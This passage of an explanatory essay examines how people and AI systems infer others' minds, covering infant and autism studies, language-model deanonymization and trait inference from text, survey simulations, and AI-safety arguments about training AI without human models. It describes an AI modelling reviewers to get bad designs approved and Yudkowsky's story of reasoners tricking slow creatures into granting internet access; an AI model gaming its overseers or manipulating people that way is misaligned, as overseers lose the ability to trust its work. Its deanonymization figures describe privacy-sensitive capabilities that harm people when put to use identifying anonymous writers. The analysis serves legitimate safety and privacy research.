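These characters had little in common with a baby, so the expectation of efficiency does not seem to depend on close resemblance. But babies' own actions may contribute to it. Amy Skerry and colleagues (2013) gave three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, mittens that stuck to toys. After practising with the mittens, the infants expected other people to reach efficiently, while infants without this practice did not.

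Observers can usefully assume that any competent agent, human or not, acts efficiently, but this only helps them find the goals that fit an action. To know which of those goals are likely, they also need to know what the agent tends to want, and people rely heavily on their own wants to judge that.

### When the other person knows less

If people use their own minds as a prior, they should make mistakes where their minds differ from other people's. The simplest difference is in what each person knows. In a 1990 experiment, Elizabeth Newton asked students to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict how often listeners would name the song. They predicted 50%, but the listeners named 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only taps. Economists have called this kind of error the curse of knowledge.

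Adults make such errors even when they know what the other person can't see. Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2003) had people hide a roll of tape in a bag and then follow instructions from someone who didn't know what the bag contained. When that person said "move the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view, about 70% of participants tried to move the bag at least once in four trials. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake more consistently. If someone moves a boy's chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is out, the children usually say he will look in the new cupboard.

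Treating yourself as evidence about others can be sound reasoning. In 1977 Lee Ross and two colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought that 62% of other students would agree, and those who refused thought that 67% would refuse. Ross called this a false consensus, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out that both groups could be reasoning well. Someone who starts out thinking that all levels of agreement are equally likely, and then observes one person's decision, even her own, should estimate that two-thirds of people would decide the same way.

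People rely too much on themselves when they judge what others think. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement (1994) found that people's own answers to a question affected their estimates of how others would answer more than a stranger's answer did, and still had some effect after they learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all answered the same way. So people do learn from evidence about others, but they start out too confident that others are like them.

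### Autistic and non-autistic people

Psychologists long described autism as a difficulty in understanding other minds. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that non-autistic people have just as much trouble understanding autistic people. He called this the double empathy problem. If we understand other people because they resemble us, misunderstanding should go both ways, and autistic people should understand each other better.

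There is fairly good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues (2016) filmed people's reactions to events such as hearing a joke or a compliment. Non-autistic viewers guessed the event less accurately when the person on film was autistic. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles to convey mental states such as mocking, much as in Heider and Simmel's film. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognizing the intended mental state when the person moving the triangles was autistic.

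The evidence that autistic people understand each other better is mixed. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had 72 people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of only autistic people kept as many details as chains of only non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. But when the team repeated the study with 311 people in 2025, mixed chains did as well as the others. Rebecca Brewer and colleagues (2016) found that both autistic and non-autistic viewers had trouble recognizing autistic people's posed facial expressions.

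One explanation is that autistic people differ from each other as much as from everyone else, so sharing a diagnosis gives them no better prior. The results would then fit the idea that resemblance makes minds readable, but they support it less strongly than the 2020 study seemed to.

### Minds of another design

People differ much less from each other than from other animals. Many dog owners believe their dogs look guilty after doing something wrong. Alexandra Horowitz (2009) tested this with 14 dogs, whose owners told them not to eat a treat and then left the room. She sometimes misled the owners about whether the dog had obeyed. The dogs' "guilty look" depended on whether the owner scolded them, not on whether they had eaten the treat. Similarly, a chimpanzee that bares its teeth in what looks like a grin is often afraid.

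The owners had seen the look many times, but their prior explained it so well that they had no reason to test that prior. Knowing an animal well therefore may not correct the error, because each new observation may seem to confirm the wrong interpretation.

Yudkowsky warned in other essays from 2008 that people make the same mistake about things that have no familiar kind of mind, such as evolution. Some biologists once expected natural selection between groups to make animals limit their own breeding when food was scarce, roughly as a considerate person would. In the 1970s, Michael Wade bred flour beetles by repeatedly selecting the groups with the smallest populations, and the beetles evolved to eat more of each other's eggs and larvae. Cannibalism keeps groups small just as well as limited breeding does, but people who ask what they would do themselves rarely think of it. Yudkowsky thinks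 people who try to predict an advanced AI by imagining themselves in its place will make the same mistake.

A prior based on resemblance can be worse than none. The learner described earlier expects a stranger to react as she would in 90% of situations. If the stranger is so different that they react the same way only half the time, as they would by chance, her log loss over 100 situations is about 174 bits. It would have been 100 bits if she had assumed nothing and given the two possible reactions equal probability.

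The same limit applies to a mind unlike ours that tries to understand people. It could not learn much about us by asking itself what it would do, so it would need another method, such as the one used by the horse Clever Hans. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that the horse was watching the questioner, whose head rose very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. After years of training with food rewards from his owner, he could read a signal that people did not know they were giving, but nothing suggests that he understood why they gave it.

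## How much can current models infer about a person from a few words?

People use their own minds as a prior when they interpret strangers. A language model instead gets a detailed prior from training on trillions of words by and about people, so it can infer a lot about a person from a few new words.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Suppose one commenter in 200 lives in Melbourne, and people there are 1,000 times as likely as others to mention hook turns. The comment then raises the odds that the writer lives there from about 1:200 to 5:1. This is about 10 bits of evidence, but only for a reader who already knows where people make hook turns.

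### Traits from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers read the comments and noted what they could infer about eight traits, such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did so 95% of the time. It scored 98% on sex, 86% on location, 78% on age and 63% on income. The location result is the most impressive, because random guessing would get someone's sex right half the time but almost never their city.

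These figures overstate what a model could infer about a typical person. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Even there, they were reasonably sure of a trait in only about a quarter of possible cases, and they tested the models only on those. They also couldn't check their own inferences with the users.

GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right after standard software had deleted place names, ages, dates and other obvious clues. Its accuracy on the easiest cases fell from 85% to 44%. Accuracy on the hardest cases fell much less, but the percentages are consistent with nine correct answers out of 13 before the deletions and eight after, which is too few cases to support a conclusion.

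### From traits to names

A few traits can identify someone. Singling out one person among 330 million Americans takes about 28 bits of information. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and sex are enough to identify 87% of the US population.

Their own system looked for accounts that belonged to the same person. In one test, it tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 candidates. The researchers had removed names and links from the forum accounts. When they set the system to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1%. But these people had once linked their two accounts publicly, so they had probably been less careful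 than someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

The system did much worse when people had shared little. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, it identified 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In both cases, 90% of its answers were right.

Base rates also matter, because in practice most anonymous accounts may have no match among the candidates. Suppose a system finds half of the people who have a match and wrongly names someone for 1% of those who don't. If only one account in 100 has a match, about two-thirds of the names it gives will be wrong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one in 10,000 accounts had a match, their method could still find 9% of matchable people, with 90% of its answers right. That would require it to give a wrong name for no more than about one in a million accounts.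 They tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

### Recognizing a writer

A current model can sometimes name the writer of a single text without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 over 15,000 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for a machine learning conference in 2020. The conference had never published the reviews or said who wrote them. With no web access and no list of candidates, the model named the right person for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model a list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

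The model also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% for those with none. It named 4 of 29 story authors when the story was under 500 words, compared with 13 of 30 when it was over 4,000 words.

The model's familiarity with a writer seems to matter more than the text itself. Desai and colleagues asked the model to rate its familiarity with each conference reviewer from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviewers it rated 0, but correctly identified the writers of 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Earlier, informal tests suggested the same. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages, but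 could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

Some of this ability comes from knowing who works on what. Claude Opus 5.5 was given five keywords about each of 34 new research papers and suggested two researchers in the field for each. Its suggestions included an author for 12% of the papers. The figure was 53% when it had the title and abstract, and 76% when it had the full text and had to name an author directly. In *claude knows who you are*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who tried Opus 4.7 on their own writing reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on subject than on style.

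A model can infer a lot about a well-known writer from a short text, but it already had most of that information. Picking one reviewer out of 3,342 takes about 12 bits, which a page of technical criticism can easily supply. Anything else the model infers about her comes from what she and others had already published. If a writer has published nothing, the model can use only the text and its general knowledge of people.

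### Predicting answers and choices

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well such general knowledge predicts a particular person's answers. They had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then had a language model answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each person would. The table gives results from the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5.

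| What the prediction used | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3 |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 |
| Demographic details | 60.4 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1 |
| The whole interview | 69.4 |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

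Given a paragraph about someone, the model predicted their opinions no better than by giving everyone the most common answer. A fifth of a two-hour interview, about 1,300 words, provided three-quarters of the improvement that the whole interview did. But those words came from throughout the interview, so they covered many more topics than 1,300 consecutive words would.

An earlier version of the study became known for a more flattering figure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites it as showing that simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own earlier answers. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on that scale. An ordinary statistical method that used demographics and other survey answers did as well as the best simulation in the table, although it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same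 questions.

The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had little information besides its prior.

The interviews did not help the model predict people's choices in games played for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. None of the simulations was more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later were a better guide to their original ones, so individuals did differ in consistent ways, but the model did not infer those differences from their accounts of themselves.

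Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices from other choices. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2025. They made it by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' decisions better than most of the models psychologists had designed for those experiments.

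One experiment, the two-step task, tests how far people plan ahead. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average log loss on this task was 0.51, equivalent to giving the option each person chose a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. The paper also points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning the task is meant to study. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with regular patterns.

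These are good reasons to doubt that Centaur explains how people think, but they don't make its predictions less accurate. A more relevant limit here is that Centaur receives each participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. Its results show what a model can predict from a record of someone's behaviour in a familiar task, which is much more information than a few words.

### Groups, individuals and stereotypes

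Models predict groups better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a small model that predicts how different groups answer surveys. On new questions from familiar kinds of survey, about 4.5% of a group's answers would have had to change to match the model's prediction. Assuming that every group answers like its whole country gave an error of 5.6%, so the model's knowledge of groups improved only slightly on the national average.

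A prior can be correct about a group and still mislead about a person. If 80% of people with a certain background hold some view, a model that attributes it to all of them will be wrong about one in five. Correcting the mistake takes evidence about the individual, and more of it if the model exaggerates the tendency. Suppose people who reject the view are twice as likely to make a certain kind of remark as people who hold it. A model that starts at 80% reaches even odds after two such remarks, while one that starts at 98% needs nearly six. With fewer than two remarks, both models predict that the person holds the view, so an accuracy score would not reveal the exaggeration.

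Current models do exaggerate in this way. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic details, the simulated people's attitudes correlated with their political ideology at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.26 for the real people. The simulated answers also varied about 30% less than the real ones. In a test with 200 participants, the demographic simulation agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time.

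Simulations based on short paragraphs people wrote about themselves still agreed much more often with a prediction from age, sex, race and politics than with the person who wrote the paragraph. Simulations based on the full interview and survey answers agreed slightly more often with the person. The correlation with ideology also fell to 0.38, so the two-hour interview and long questionnaire corrected just over half of the exaggeration.

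### Piecing together scattered hints

Besides using evidence about a person in its prompt, a model can draw conclusions from hints scattered across its training data, even if no single document states the conclusion. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, as opposed to in-context learning.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 further on statements about the distances between known cities and a mystery one, such as "City 50337". Each statement gave only one distance, and the known city was always at least 2,000 kilometres from the mystery one. When asked to identify the mystery city, the model named the right one 56% of the time across five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, without writing out any reasoning. It could also often pick out a typical local food, which the training statements never mentioned.

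This is remarkable, but the model had a lot of data to learn from. It received about 5,000 slightly inaccurate distances for each city, while three exact ones are normally enough to locate a point on a globe. Its earlier training data also covered Paris extensively, so it only had to connect a new label with existing information about the city. A town that nobody had written about would probably have been much harder.

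The method was unreliable on other tasks. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of arithmetic functions could often state the rule for simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones. When the examples mixed two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so current models may be more reliable. Treutlein and colleagues built each dataset around the facts to be inferred, whereas real hints are mixed in with irrelevant documents.

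*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* later applied the idea to a person. It reports that training a model on 90 harmless biographical details of a historical figure led it to adopt his persona, even though the details did not uniquely identify him. Here, too, the model already had the information linking the details to him.

The same ability can produce false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models link ideas that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. Suppose a model learns about several people who live in Lyon, speak French and play chess. Given a new person from Lyon, it may infer correctly that she speaks French but also infer, wrongly, that she plays chess. Telling the two inferences apart requires knowledge about people that the examples don't contain.

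## What could an AI trained without data about people infer from traces of them?

An AI never trained on text by or about people would lack nearly all of this knowledge, and some safety researchers see that as an advantage. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, calls for more work on AI without human models, meaning any representations inside an AI system that let it predict what people think, want or do.

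Their first reason is that people could check such an AI's work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and reviewers approve the design. If the AI knows about trains but not about reviewers, the design is probably good. If it also has an accurate model of the reviewers, it may have found a bad design that appeals to them. If good designs always pass review and 5% of bad designs also pass, approval is 20 times as likely for a good design, which is over 4 bits of evidence. If the AI knows the reviewers well enough to get 80% of its bad designs past them, approval provides only about a third of a bit.

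Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. In 2019 a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was training overnight. OpenAI had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. An AI that knew only about puzzles could not have failed this way, because it would have had no information about what people dislike. It would also be less able to manipulate people and less likely to contain a simulated person detailed enough to suffer.

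Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that an AI without human models would be much less useful. People want very few of the things a powerful system could do, and singling those out takes a lot of information about people. For example, the fastest train might brake hard enough to injure its passengers, so someone has to tell the AI designing it what passengers can stand. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty, and when Garrabrant and Shah discussed it in 2021, they agreed that it is smaller for some tasks than for others. Physics requires less knowledge of people than marketing does. Shah gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a useful system that needs little such knowledge. But he thought general reasoning would be much harder to produce without learning it from people.

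Shah's objection seems right for any AI meant to act in the world on our behalf. It also means that a useful AI of this kind would always have some traces of people to work from, such as the specification for the trains. The safety of the design therefore depends on how much the AI could infer from those traces.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In his well-known 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a good enough reasoner needs very little data. In the story, stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, in a pattern of ones and zeros. After six weeks people on Earth have about four million bits, which they arrange in a grid. Ten years later they receive a second grid, and then more. They work out that the grids are pictures of a five-dimensional world and infer much of its physics. Eventually they learn to understand the creatures who live there and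 trick one into building machines for them. People think extremely fast compared with these creatures, as an advanced AI might compared with people.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He wrote that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But a webcam picture can contain millions of bits, and picking one theory out of a million takes only about 20.

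In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that the pictures can't separate rival theories. The apple speeds up as it falls, which would happen under Newton's theory of gravity, but also if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship or the ground pulled on everything in the same way. Newton's theory requires an enormous mass outside the picture, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations should favour the others. Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. Their gravity would move each one only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, far less than a breeze would. Physicists solved such problems with experiments that isolated one force at a time, which more frames of the same apple can't do. Titotal later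 reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory nor general relativity.

Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that Newton's theory shouldn't count as the default. General relativity predicts almost exactly the same motion for everyday objects, so the choice depends on which theory is simpler. Einstein's main equation fits on one line, and a mind as familiar with curved space as we are with flat space might find it just as natural. Newton's law is easier to compute with, but that doesn't make it simpler. The essay's author responded that Einstein's theory was the simplest account of everything Einstein knew, including how light and electricity behave, but a reasoner with three frames knows none of this. Byrnes did not defend the claim about three frames and said it might be an overstatement.

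Byrnes is right that a simple theory can be hard to compute with. This is enough to support Yudkowsky's literal claim, which is only that an ideal reasoner would consider general relativity. But the critic is right that the reasoner could do little with the idea, since after three frames it might be considering thousands of theories with no way to tell which to rely on.

In Yudkowsky's story, people also get far more data for understanding minds than for understanding physics. They take half an hour of the creatures' time to learn the creatures' psychology and persuade them to give internet access. At one picture every ten years, they receive about 350,000 pictures in that time, some of which show the creatures trying to teach a language. This seems realistic, because a description of a mind is much longer than the laws of physics. The known laws might fit in a kilobyte, but nobody could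 work out from them what a dog is without knowing a great deal about the history of life on Earth.

An AI trained without data about people would depend heavily on its prior. That prior could come from a general preference for simplicity, a theory of how agents behave, the AI's own workings, or what its designers unintentionally built into it.

### A preference for simplicity

Solomonoff's simplicity prior eventually works for any computable subject, so with enough data it should be good at predicting what people do, but it would not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer knows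 what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help, and ask whether this knowledge determines the reward function and the planner.

Suppose a beginner keeps losing at chess, and we know which move he would make in every position. At least four explanations fit:

- He wants to win, and chooses whatever looks best for that one move ahead.
- He wants to lose, and chooses whatever looks worst for that one move ahead.
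- He wants only to make exactly these moves, and always succeeds.
- He wants nothing, and makes these moves out of habit.

All four predict every move he makes, so even a lifetime of games would provide no evidence for choosing between them. But an AI that wanted to help him should coach him if the first is true and let him lose if the second is true.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The program for the second explanation is the program for the first with two minus signs added, one for his goal and one for how he pursues it, and they cancel out. The third and fourth explanations need only a few instructions on top of any program that produces his moves, so they can't be much longer than the shortest such program. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for any programming language in which these small changes are easy to write. They also argued, without proving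 it, that any explanation we would consider reasonable must be longer, because it has to specify which of his moves are mistakes and how bad they are, and the moves alone don't determine that.

Critics reply that the same reasoning would stop anyone from discovering the laws of physics, since one could always describe the universe as a list of events without any laws. This reply is fairly convincing in the chess player's case. A list of his moves in every position would be astronomically long, so the shortest program that reproduces his play may well contain the goal of winning and a rule for looking one move ahead. Anyone who found that program could read his goal from it. But two extra minus signs would add only a few bits to the program, so simplicity is only weak evidence that he isn't trying to lose.

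Armstrong answered that physicists only have to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run. Someone who wants to know a person's preferences also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Most of us think a shopper who pays more for better chocolate is following a preference, while one who pays more because she has just seen a high number is biased. A program could predict both purchases without distinguishing preference from bias.

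Even if the chess player told us that he wants to win, we couldn't be sure, because a player who pursued all his goals backwards would say the same thing if he wanted to lose. An AI that relies on what people say has to assume that they usually describe their wishes correctly, and Armstrong and Mindermann think some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Armstrong argued in a follow-up, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, that simple assumptions can pick out a reasonable reward function, but it is still hard to find assumptions that are true of people. Filan (2020), a podcast host who interviewed Shah about Shah's attempt to learn people's goals, explains that the simplest assumption is that people pursue their goals perfectly. They don't, and nobody knows exactly how they fall short, so Shah tried to learn their goals and their failings at the same time.

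People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This is a poverty of the stimulus argument about minds instead of grammar, but it does not settle where the assumptions come from. People have also wanted things, made mistakes and regretted them, and this experience may help them recognize mistakes in others. An AI trained without data about people would not have had human wants, so it would find it harder to recognize human mistakes.

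The result gives little reason to think that an AI trained without data about people would be unable to manipulate them. Manipulation requires predicting how people will react, and an AI can do that without knowing what they really want.

### A theory of how agents behave

An AI might instead expect people to pursue their goals as well as they can with limited time, memory and energy. On this view, the beginner looks only one move ahead because looking further takes effort. Ten-month-olds who infer a character's preferences from how high it will jump seem to use a simple version of this idea.

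Such a theory assumes that the beginner is a reasonably competent planner, so it would reject the explanation that he always does the opposite of what would achieve his goals. But this competence is still assumed rather than discovered. Natural selection could not have weeded out a creature that wanted to starve and always did the opposite of what it wanted, because such a creature would eat as well as any other.

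Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more ambitious version, which would explain many human biases as good uses of limited thinking in our ancestors' environment. They think it could in theory supply a prior on how people plan, but that working it out would be extremely difficult. It also assumes that people's goals roughly match reproductive success, which evolution selects for, and the use of contraception shows that they don't.

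An AI could still infer quite a lot from a general theory of agents. Anything that evolved needs energy, has some way to avoid damage, and can't pay attention to everything at once. In Yudkowsky's story, Earth's evolutionary psychologists guess that the creatures reproduce asexually, because this seems the most likely way for such slow thinkers to have developed technology. Nothing in the story confirms the guess. The general theory would fit a huge variety of creatures, most of which would have little in common with us.

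### The AI's own workings

An AI could also use its own mind as a model of people, as simulation theory says people do with each other, but its inferences might be badly wrong if it doesn't share human cognitive architecture.

The chess program AlphaZero chooses its moves assuming that its opponent will play roughly as it would. Suppose a more general AI made the same assumption about a beginner, and then saw him give away his queen. It would never do this when trying to win, so it might well conclude that he is trying to lose. People are less likely to make this error because they have blundered themselves.

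People might share some features of the AI's own thinking. Garrabrant has considered whether human decision-making has a core that isn't specific to humans, though he was unsure. An AI that had learned to plan with little memory, for example, might recognize the shortcuts people take. But it could find out which features it shares with people only by testing its predictions against data about people. Until then, it would do better to treat its own reactions as weak evidence about people.

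### What designers leave behind

Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who chose them. An AI trained without text about people would still receive its data in formats that people designed and work on problems that people care about.

Digital photographs, for example, record red, green and blue because most people have three kinds of colour receptor in their eyes. In Yudkowsky's story, people notice that each cell of the grid contains four groups of eight bits, and immediately guess that the senders see four basic colours. An AI that knew something about light and eyes could make a similar guess about us from a digital photograph.

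The specification for a transit system would reveal much more. It might include the width of the seats, the height of the steps and the number of passengers each hour. From these figures, an AI could estimate how big people are, see that most of them travel twice a day and hardly any travel at three in the morning, and infer that they rest at the same time. A few hundred such numbers might reveal a lot about human bodies and routines, but would reveal very little about what passengers believe or how someone might deceive them.

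Developers also pass on information whenever they correct the system. If they reject a flawed design, change the AI and try again, they gradually select for designs that pass their review, even if the AI has no model of the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from an AI that plans around its reviewers. The small amount of information in the reviews supports their view. A yes or no provides at most one bit, so 10,000 reviews provide at most 10,000 bits, about as much as five pages of text at 4 bits per token.

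Traces left by designers are less general than a theory of agents or a preference for simplicity, but they come from people, so what an AI infers about people from them is more likely to be true.

### Where the comparison with grammar fails

Children's biases suit human language because the two share a history. An AI trained only on, say, physics and mathematics would have no such history with people. Its biases wouldn't be random, since people designed it and chose its problems, but its designers would have been trying to make it good at physics rather than at understanding people. Children's ability to learn grammar from little data therefore gives us no reason to expect that this AI would have a prior suited to learning about people.

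Even a perfect prior about general structure would leave out many local facts. A child born knowing all of English grammar would still have to learn that English speakers call a dog "dog", because no principle determines this. If she already knew 10,000 words by sound and 10,000 meanings, she would need about 118,000 bits of information, or 15 kilobytes, to match them correctly. Many photographs take up more space than that, but a photograph of an apple would not help her, because it contains no information about words. Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit of data provides no information about a quantity unrelated to it.

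Customs work the same way. An AI could work out that drivers who share a road should all keep to the same side, but it would need data to learn which side. It might also expect people to have allies and rivals without knowing who those allies and rivals are or what people find insulting. Manipulating people usually requires knowing such details. But an AI with the right general expectations could learn them quickly from data, so its ignorance would last only as long as people kept that data from it.

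### Models with gaps in their reading

AlphaZero learned without any human games, but it only plays board games, so researchers can't ask it about people. The closest experiments train more general systems on ordinary text about people, leaving out one subject or everything after a certain date.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8 to 9% of the total. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks but lacked the knowledge the researchers had tried to remove. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach it with up to 300 million tokens of related text.

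So the models had not inferred the missing knowledge from the rest of their training data. Much of that knowledge consists of specific laboratory results, such as which mutations appeared in a particular virus, and these can't be worked out from general biology. But when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the models could use it, because they had enough general knowledge to understand it. A model with a similar gap about people might also fill it quickly from a few pages, if it knew enough about related subjects to understand them.

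Other researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such projects. Some are yearly series that let researchers test forecasts without hindsight. Ranke-4B is a set of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, one of the largest date-limited models, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

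Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the decline levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar drop around the cutoff dates of several models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. We would expect this if most events depend on details that earlier text doesn't determine.

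Talkie's answers include some later facts, such as that the United Nations exists and that Germany was divided. Levine and colleagues blame their filter, and they are surely right, since nobody could infer the name of the United Nations from text written before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* treats any correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of leaked text. This is sensible for names and dates, but it means that a correct inference would be counted as a leak. Talkie's leaks suggest that keeping all traces of people from an AI would be very hard, because Levine and colleagues had to enforce only one date and still missed some text.

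A programming test comes closer to testing what a model can infer about something wholly unfamiliar. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write others. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model was given a function that encoded messages with a simple cipher and wrote one that decoded them by changing a plus to a minus. Larger models did slightly better, but models of the same design trained on web text, which includes programs, did far better. Levine and colleagues also mention, but did not test, a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

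*Chronologic* (2026) studies the reverse problem of how well models represent the past. It scored models by the probabilities they assigned to different answers about earlier periods, and talkie did best. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance because they assigned higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers than to authentic ones. Modern models are trained on a great deal of text about the past, so even a well-informed learner can go wrong if it expects others to resemble what it knows best.

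None of these experiments tests anything close to an AI trained without data about people. Talkie was trained on no text about the 1950s, but its countless novels, letters and court cases describe things people still do, such as falling in love and lying about money. Its gaps are therefore more informative about local facts than about whether an AI could work out what people are like from a train timetable. These models are also small, and a much stronger one might recover things that talkie could not.
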